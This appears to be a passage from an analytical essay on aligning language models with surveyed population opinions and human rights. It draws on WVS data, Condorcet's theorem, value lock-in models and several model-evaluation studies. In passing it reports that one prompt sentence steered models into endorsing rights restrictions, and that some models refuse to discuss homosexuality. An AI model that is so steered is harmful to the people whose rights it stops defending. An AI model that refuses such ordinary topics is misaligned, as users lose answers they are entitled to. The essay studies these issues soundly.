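This argument is strong where its conditions hold, but there are several reasons to doubt that they hold for moral and political questions. If p is below 50%, the majority of a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. The WVS suggests that this happens. Most Jordanians agreed with the jobs statement, while Germans who took a side rejected it by two to one. If the theorem's conditions held, majorities this clear in samples this large would almost never be wrong. So if the statement has the same correct answer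 in both countries, the conditions must fail in at least one of them. The correct answer could differ, for instance because unemployment is higher in one country, but then a model would need to know about unemployment as well as opinion.

It is also hard to find out p, the probability that a respondent is right. Kim and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 for systems that learn from professional ethicists' intuitions. To check that experts are usually right, researchers would need to identify the right answers independently, in which case they could rely on those answers from the start. The same applies to survey respondents. Researchers could test people's record on questions that nearly everyone now regards as settled, such as who should be allowed to vote, but past majorities often got those questions wrong.

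It is also doubtful that respondents' answers are independent. If a thousand people get their view of divorce from the same church, their answers provide little more evidence than the church's view alone. Surveying more people also doesn't cancel out a bias they share. Kim and colleagues mention, for example, that people systematically give too little weight to future generations.

Where the theorem applies, it supports giving the majority answer rather than reproducing the share of people who chose each answer. Suppose that 70% of a population answers a two-option question correctly. One model gives the correct answer 70% of the time, and another always gives the majority answer. The first model agrees with a randomly drawn respondent with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the second with probability 0.7.

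| Model | Matches a random respondent | Gives the correct answer | OpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in proportion | 58% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Always gives the majority answer | 70% | 100% | 0.7 |

When 70% of a population gives the right answer to a question, a model that always gives that answer gets a lower survey agreement score than one that gives it 70% of the time. Yet anyone who trusts the majority should want the model to always give the majority's answer. Similarly, if 70% of doctors recommend one treatment and 30% recommend another, a patient who trusts the majority would want the first treatment, not a 30% chance of getting the second.

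Giving an answer 70% of the time, as the proportional model does, is a poor way to express 70% confidence in it. Stating the uncertainty in every reply is much more useful to the person asking than giving a confident wrong answer three times in ten. The figure would also be wrong as a measure of confidence. If Condorcet's conditions hold and 70% of a large sample choose one answer, that answer is almost certainly correct, so a model's confidence in it should be far higher than 70%.

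*Beyond Marginal Distributions* describes representativeness as separate from safety, helpfulness and factuality. Researchers can often judge those qualities one reply at a time, but only a whole distribution of replies can be representative, so a score for representativeness can't replace a test of correctness.

### Fairness

The fairness argument seems stronger, because it doesn't assume that the population is right. A few companies make the chatbots that people use in very different societies. If a chatbot gives Jordanians the opinions of Finns, Jordanians can reasonably ask who decided that it should. Durmus and colleagues worry that a model that over-represents some opinions could promote the worldview of dominant groups and make people's beliefs more alike.

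Gabriel starts from John Rawls's observation that people hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can, on reflection, accept as fair.

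One possible source of principles for AI is an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. Another is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and under human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from it and those who lose out. Neither requires a poll, and a principle chosen behind the veil could be unpopular with people who currently benefit from breaking it.

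Gabriel also considers adding up people's actual views, which is closer to what a survey does, and finds serious obstacles. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they have learned to expect less. Some people's preferences concern how others should live, including others' sexuality, so counting those preferences can restrict the freedom of the people concerned. And there may be no consistent collective view to find, a problem that Condorcet also discovered. Imagine that a population ranks three national priorities, with a third of people holding each of these orders:

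- public order, then free speech, then low prices
- free speech, then low prices, then public order
- low prices, then public order, then free speech

Suppose two-thirds of a population prefer public order to free speech, two-thirds prefer free speech to low prices, and two-thirds prefer low prices to public order. Whichever of the three a model puts first, a majority prefers one of the others.

Copying shares would avoid this problem, since the model would put each priority first a third of the time. The best argument for copying shares is that it would not shift public opinion. Models can change people's minds. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. They also cite one in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponents, was more persuasive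 than humans 64.4% of the time.

Suppose that 70% of people hold a view, that everyone asks a model about it, and that one person in ten adopts the view the model expresses. If the model expresses the majority view 70% of the time, the share who hold it stays at 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 70% = 70%. If the model always expresses the majority view, the share rises to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%, and the minority would keep shrinking if this were repeated.

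A person who wants models to have no overall effect on opinion has some reason to favour a model that gives each answer as often as the public does. But this reason has nothing to do with whether the answers are right, and copying the public preserves bad opinions as well as good ones. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, with effects that lasted at least two months. A model that affirmed each conspiracy theory as often as the public believes it would not have had this benefit.

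A model that copies poll shares also affects individuals oddly. It keeps overall opinion the same by persuading some people of one view and others of its opposite, more or less by chance. A model could instead avoid favouring the majority by setting out the reasonable positions, as Overton pluralism requires. Fairness gives developers a good reason not to impose one group's values, but several policies would be fair, and copying poll shares is not the most attractive of them.

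### If the questions have no correct answers

A researcher might accept all of this but call it irrelevant, because questions of value have no correct answers. Santurkar and colleagues describe their questions this way. Moral judgements are the difficult cases, since the other survey items ask about facts or the respondent's own life.

In a 2025 article, LaCroix and Luccioni argue from the uncertainty about moral judgements that a benchmark of ethics is impossible. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a way to score systems against it. If engineers scored self-driving cars by their agreement with responses to the Moral Machine website, they would be measuring how closely the cars' decisions match its users' opinions. A company could then advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's, but the test would support that claim only if the responses were a good guide to moral facts, and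 there may be no moral facts.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true. Moral realists think a claim such as "murder is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone believes. Emotivists think it expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Error theorists think such claims are meant to state facts but are all false, because no moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but they object that people who build ethics benchmarks assume realism without defending it. They add that even if realism is true, no dataset can cover the endless variety of unusual situations a system will meet.

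LaCroix and Luccioni's last argument is weaker than their conclusion. A driving test also leaves out most situations, but it still provides evidence about how somebody drives. Their main point applies to anyone who presents agreement with a survey as a measure of ethics, but not to Santurkar and colleagues, who claim to measure only agreement. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend asking which values a system has, and whose they are, instead of how ethical it is.

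If moral questions have no correct answers, the population's answers aren't correct either, so a model that differs from them has made no mistake. Few people think there is a correct favourite flavour of ice cream, and nobody concludes that a model ought to prefer vanilla as often as the public does. The argument for matching a population would need another premise, such as that matching is fair, and the objections to that premise would apply again.

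People who doubt that there are moral facts can still criticise moral opinions. A judgement may rest on a false belief, as when someone opposes immigration because they believe in a crime wave that never happened. It may also conflict with the person's other judgements. Surveys leave out the reasons we would need to distinguish such answers from sound ones. Spizzirri finds that these reasons are also missing from the choices people make when they rate a model's replies.

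### Changes in moral opinion

Opinions change over time, so a model that matches a population today may not match it in ten years. If agreement showed that an answer was right, the right answer would change whenever the survey results did, even if nobody had found a new reason to think differently. A relativist can accept this, but other people would want to know whether the population had learned something, forgotten something or followed a fashion.

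Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, study how AI might affect such changes. Their July 2026 paper uses a mathematical model and simulations, not survey data. It represents a person's values by V and a personal AI assistant's picture of those values by M. The values that would work best in current social conditions are E. At each step the assistant updates its picture:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

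A high λ means that the assistant learns quickly, and a low λ that its picture goes out of date. The person is also changing. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, the change at each step is

V(t+1) − V(t) = α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

The first term is the assistant's pull towards its picture of the person, with strength α. The second is what the person learns from experience, at rate w. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person's values eventually follow at the same speed but remain behind by a constant distance:

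E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

If the assistant has no influence, α is 0 and the distance is v/w. With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, the distance is four times as large. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, so that λ is 0.01, the distance is 31 times as large. The assistant holds the person back because it reflects their past values. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. The person may not notice it, because in their model people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both are out of step with the world.

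A chatbot trained once on WVS wave 7 and never updated would resemble an assistant with a λ of 0. The distance would keep growing for as long as conditions changed and the chatbot had any influence. The comparison is loose, because the assistants in the simulation learn from individuals, not national surveys. The equations also assume that some set of values suits each environment best. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims about this, and that resisting a social process can be a moral necessity. Their result therefore shows how a fixed target could slow change, but not whether a given change would be an improvement.

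Spizzirri reaches a related conclusion by argument, and sees the danger in any specification of values that has stopped updating. Newer surveys would solve only part of this problem, because a model retrained on each new survey would follow opinion even when opinion got worse. The surveys would also become less informative if many respondents had formed their views in conversation with the same few models. Agreement between models and people could then rise because people had moved towards the models, and it would be even harder to defend the assumption that respondents judge independently, which Condorcet's theorem requires.

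### What a low score can reveal

Developers can still learn from a low score that they have overlooked a group, such as the people over 65 who were almost absent from OpenAI's early raters. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that widowed people and those who often attend religious services may also be hard to recruit through the usual companies. A low score for agreement with older people suggests that nobody with their experience had a chance to object when a reply ignored something important to them, but it doesn't show that their answers are right.

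Durmus and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on more text in other languages, recruit more varied people to give feedback, and write more inclusive principles. Developers could then use the researchers' dataset to measure how each change affects a model's answers. These remedies are easier to justify than training on the survey answers, because they bring in people's reasons and knowledge as well as their conclusions. For example, if widowed raters point out that a model's pension advice assumes two incomes, correcting this improves the advice even if the model's score for widowed people stays the same.

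To interpret a low score, developers need to look at the survey questions that produced it. A model's answers may differ from a group's because the model has little information about the group's lives, because it was not trained on the group's arguments, or because its answers take those arguments into account but reflect good reasons to reject them. The score may also be low only because the group's answers are unusually one-sided or divided, regardless of the model's information.

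Opinions can also matter to a moral decision as facts about the people it affects. Kim and colleagues (2018) give the example of a thief who takes a watch from a shop because the thief wants it and can get away with it. Their test is whether the thief could rationally believe that the theft would still succeed if everyone with the same reasons stole. The theft fails this test because shops would improve their security. A poll could give a rough idea of what it is rational to believe about shops and security, but the theft is wrong because of the principle behind the test.

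Kim and colleagues argued in 2019 that ethical principles set the conditions an action must meet, and that observation, including of what people value, shows whether the action meets them. For example, a doctor might ask a model whether to tell the patient or the family first about a serious diagnosis. If the principle is to respect the patient's wishes, it helps to know that many people in the patient's community would want the family to be told first, though the doctor would do better to ask the patient.

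## When matching a population conflicts with human rights

On some questions in the World Values Survey (WVS), representing a population and respecting human rights require different answers. One is whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of respondents in New Zealand answered that this is never justified, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that always answers "never" would have to give a different answer 9% of the time to match New Zealand and 77% of the time to match Tajikistan.

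Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, everyone is equal in dignity and rights, whatever most people in their country think. People need rights most when those around them disagree, so a right that a majority could cancel would protect few people. Questions about women's roles and homosexuality raise the same conflict between majority opinion and equal rights.

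### Closeness to the West and respect for rights

Models' default answers tend to be closest to those of people in Western countries, and many researchers want to correct this. Zhou and colleagues asked whether models whose answers are further from Western ones also give answers that show less respect for human rights. Without naming a country, they put the WVS wave 7 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM (a model trained on text in 46 languages) and Qwen (a Chinese model).

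For each model, they ranked the countries by how similar their people's answers were to the model's, using Jensen-Shannon similarity. They compared this ranking with five others, one for each letter of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). These used Samuel Huntington's classification of Western countries, average years of schooling, an index of industrial competitiveness, national income per person, and Freedom House's scores for political rights. Leaving out a correction for ties, the match between two rankings is

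τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs of countries that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Three of the models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, then read each question and answer alongside the Declaration and decided which articles, if any, the answer violated. A violation counted if at least two of the three found it. The researchers repeated this with regional charters from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab states and Africa. The table gives τ for the two letters on which the models differed most, followed by the share of each model's answers that violated at least one article.

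| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ, Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| τ, democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| ASEAN declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

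Zhou and colleagues report that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. These figures are the gap from GPT-4 in percentage points. GPT-3.5, the most Western model overall, had almost the same violation rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and the highest rate of any model under the ASEAN declaration. It also agreed that a man should know where his girlfriend or wife is at all times. GPT-4 had the lowest rate under every charter, which could have more to do with how OpenAI trained it than with its closeness to the West.

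The judging adds further doubt because language models did it, and three of them judged their own answers. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert settling their disagreements, and found that the models judged 91% correctly. But if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never reported one would be right about 86% of the time. The 9% error rate is also larger than any difference between models in the table, so the ranking could change if the judges made more mistakes about some models than others.

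Some of the answers counted as violations describe abuses without endorsing them. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in their country's elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", which would be true in many countries, but the judges counted it as a violation of political rights. Even the human checkers disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates a right or is a personal preference. Zhou and colleagues recommend that future studies use a smaller set of questions with clear legal or ethical relevance.

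The survey answers are better evidence of a conflict. Among the countries compared, agreement that a man who cannot father children is not a real man was highest in Zimbabwe and lowest in Japan. Training a model to match Zimbabwean answers to this question will make it agree with that statement more often, whether or not BLOOM really violates more rights than GPT-4.

### When support for rights depends on the user

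A chatbot may also adapt to a population when a user mentions a country or religion. Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI*, tested this in February 2024 with ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini. They wrote eight homophobic statements, for example that being gay is immoral or that gay people should not have equal rights. They submitted each one alone and with each of four introductions, in which the user claimed to live in Russia, to live in Saudi Arabia, to be an Orthodox Christian or to be a conservative Muslim. Ten repetitions per chatbot produced 800 replies.

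The researchers classified the text of the replies by hand. They labeled a passage relativist if it stressed that views differ between religions and cultures and called for respect for those differences, and rights-based if it supported gay people or LGBTQ+ people generally by appealing to human rights, dignity or the harm of discrimination. An earlier version of the paper, Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues' *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers across Different Country and Religious Contexts* (2024), gives the percentage of all words in the replies that fell into each category.

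| User's stated background | ChatGPT, relativist | ChatGPT, rights-based | Bard, relativist | Bard, rights-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 19.9% |
| Conservative Muslim | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Orthodox Christian | 10.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 17.9% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 23.7% |
| Lives in Russia | 17.1% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 23.5% |

Bard defended gay people's rights to users in Saudi Arabia and Russia at least as much as to anyone else, but much less when the user mentioned a religion. The share of its words that expressed explicit support of any kind fell from 54% to 28%. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that people more often discuss countries in terms of their human rights records, and religions in terms of their values.

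Neither chatbot began to agree with the homophobic statements, and passages that endorsed or validated such views never exceeded 2% of the words. Bard's replies to religious users often stressed an individual approach to faith, which might persuade a believer more than the Universal Declaration would, so replies that mention rights less don't necessarily support them less. Both chatbots are long out of date, and the researchers tested them only in English.

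More recent models also give varying answers, depending on the language of the question. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right. The scenarios covered 24 articles of the Universal Declaration, mild and severe restrictions, and three settings: normal times, civil unrest and a natural disaster. GPT-4.1 wrote them, and Google Translate translated them into seven other languages, making 1,152 in all. The models replied in free text, and GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

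Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 had the widest range, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. All the models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more than limits on political and civil rights. They also endorsed severe restrictions more after a natural disaster than during civil unrest.

A high rating isn't necessarily a mistake, because rights can conflict. A government may have good reason to close roads after an earthquake, for example. The differences between languages are harder to defend, because the scenarios were the same. Those differences also don't show that the models were representing Chinese or Hindi speakers, since Samway and colleagues didn't compare the replies with those populations' opinions. GPT-4.1's ratings are reasonable but rough. Two people who rated 100 of the replies gave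 the same rating 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 95% of the time. GPT-4.1 was two or more points away from either of them on four replies.

Steering had a larger effect than language. The researchers told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the two instructions produced ratings 3.10 points apart on average, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B, which averaged 2.27 without instructions, endorsed nearly every restriction when told to defend government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 2.4. A steerable model is useful for simulating survey respondents, but a user or company can also make it stop defending rights by adding one sentence to the prompt.

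A model's support for a right can also depend on whose right it is. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked seven models whether members of 205 national and stateless groups should have rights such as a fair trial or return to their country. Four of the models hedged, by bringing in an opposing view, significantly more often for some groups than for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups. None of the models hedged about slavery or torture.

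### A floor that opinion cannot override

One way to prevent such variation is to fix some requirements that no population's opinion can change. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, call these requirements a floor. Their floor has four parts, each with a standard other than what people prefer:

- **Competence** means solving the user's actual problem, judged by results. A business plan is good if the business works, not if the user likes the plan.
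- **Accuracy** means agreement with the facts.
- **Honesty** means that a model doesn't say what its own internal probabilities indicate is false or misleading.
- **Lawfulness** means not undermining rules that apply predictably and equally to everyone, for example by helping someone pay a bribe. It doesn't require obedience to every unjust law.

Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how a model may pursue it. For example, a model may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial, no matter how many sales that would bring. If it can't help without breaking a limit, it should refuse.

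Above the human-rights floor, Kazeev and Phan want models to adapt, for example by using local conventions and asking which country's law applies to a contract. On genuine trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation, they favour Overton pluralism, where the model presents the range of reasonable views. They object to distributional pluralism when it means that a model expresses misogyny exactly as often as the population does.

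Kazeev and Phan cite cases where common opinion falls below the floor set by human rights. Fewer than half of WVS respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, although the World Health Organization has documented its harms. Kazeev and Phan also cite the roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt who say people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. This is weaker evidence, because people can say a practice is common and still hate it. They make the same mistake of treating such reports as approval when they cite the 68% of Europeans who agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services.

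This floor doesn't list human rights, and it doesn't clearly cover all the cases that motivate it. Accuracy rules out calling homosexuality an illness, and competence counts against advising parents to hit their children. But the opinion that gay people should not marry is neither a factual error nor a lie. Lawfulness doesn't clearly exclude such views either, since a government can apply a law against same-sex relationships predictably and to everyone.

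Kazeev and Phan allow a model to adapt when no external benchmark makes one side correct and both sides respect the floor. They also say that values such as gender roles have no such benchmark. Together, these claims seem to allow a model to tell users in some countries that wives should obey their husbands, which Kazeev and Phan clearly don't want. A developer who wants to prevent this needs to add a principle of equal rights to the floor.

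### Whether a floor imposes one culture's values

Critics argue that human rights are Western values presented as universal. The Universal Declaration emphasises individual freedoms, and the General Assembly adopted it when most of Africa was under colonial rule. Western governments have also used human rights to advance their own interests, as Vicsek and colleagues acknowledge. A critic may ask why it is acceptable to give Jordanians a chatbot with the Declaration's values built in if it is wrong to give them one with Finnish opinions.

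Vicsek and colleagues answer with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's argument that human rights came from the growth of markets and modern states, not from deep roots in Western culture. Western countries paid little attention to such rights before these changes, and they still violate them, as the United States did at Guantanamo. Javed and colleagues accept that human rights law has a colonial legacy but cite a reply by Prabhakaran and colleagues that people have also used human rights to resist authoritarian governments and foreign intervention. The regional charters share the Universal Declaration's commitment to dignity and equality, but the African charter gives more weight to collective rights, and the ASEAN and Arab documents give more to state sovereignty and local values.

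These replies show that human rights have support outside the West, but not that those rights are justified. The charters record what governments were willing to sign, which is only another kind of agreement. But an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is right either. The critic's complaint that powerful societies should not impose their values on weaker ones is also a moral principle meant to apply to everyone.

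Deferring to local opinion still takes a side, because people within a country disagree. In Tajikistan, 23% of respondents rejected wife-beating in all circumstances. A survey gives equal weight to a man who beats his wife and to the wife, although only she is harmed. Vicsek and colleagues add that relativists tend to treat a culture as something its members have agreed on, overlooking the coercion and propaganda that helped shape it.

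The same objection applies to Kazeev and Phan's own floor, which a critic could call a bundle of Western Enlightenment values. They concede that any defence of it comes from within some tradition. They think the floor is different because researchers can check its parts against something other than popular preference. This makes it easier to measure, but doesn't show that it should take priority. Researchers could also check whether a model ever embarrasses its users, but they wouldn't learn from that whether honesty should override tact.

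Kazeev and Phan also reply that people need accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules to achieve almost any goal. This argument works well for accuracy but is less convincing for honesty, since they note that flattering illusions can help people persevere. They still exclude beneficial lies. Many people would support that moral choice, but usefulness alone doesn't justify it.

The question of who gets to set the floor remains. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Developers would still have the final say unless a law took it away. Training on people's preferences has the same problem, because developers also choose whose preferences to collect.

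### Using a floor together with a survey score

A floor and a survey agreement score can work together if each applies to the right questions.

| Question to the model | What the floor decides | What the survey can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is a man ever justified in beating his wife? | The answer is no for every user, if the floor includes equal rights | How many people the answer will surprise |
| What do people in Tajikistan think about this? | The answer must be accurate | The correct answer, within the survey's margin of error |
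| Should a country put growth or conservation first? | Several answers are acceptable | Whose priorities the model's default answer favours |

When a user asks what people in Tajikistan think, an accurate answer has to agree with the survey. A model that wrongly reported that nearly everyone there rejects wife-beating would not protect anyone's rights, and it could mislead someone planning a campaign against domestic violence.

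For default answers, developers should report scores on the questions that the floor settles separately from scores on the rest. Suppose the floor settles 20 of a questionnaire's 100 questions. One model always respects the floor, so its agreement score is only 0.3 on those 20, but it scores 0.9 on the other 80. Another model copies the population's prejudices and scores 1.0 on the 20, but 0.75 on the other 80. Averaged over all 100 questions, the first model scores 0.78 and the second 0.80. The second looks more representative, although it violates people's rights and scores lower on the 80 questions where several answers are acceptable.

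Kazeev and Phan recommend training models to meet the human rights floor first and adapting them to populations only within its limits. They also want developers to check that versions adapted to particular places and groups still meet it. These checks have to count refusals separately, because a model that refuses to discuss homosexuality, as some do, never violates the floor on that subject even though it gives users no answer affirming that gay people have equal rights.

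Developers will still disagree about which questions the floor settles. One difficult case is the WVS statement that citizens should have priority for jobs. The Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to work and to equal treatment regardless of national origin, yet most countries require foreigners to have a permit before they can take a job. A developer could reasonably treat the statement as a violation of equal rights or as an acceptable political position. The levels of agreement, 93% in Jordan and 27% in Germany, don't determine which reading is right. But if the developer considers the position acceptable, they can use those figures to help check whether the model treats one country's view as the default.
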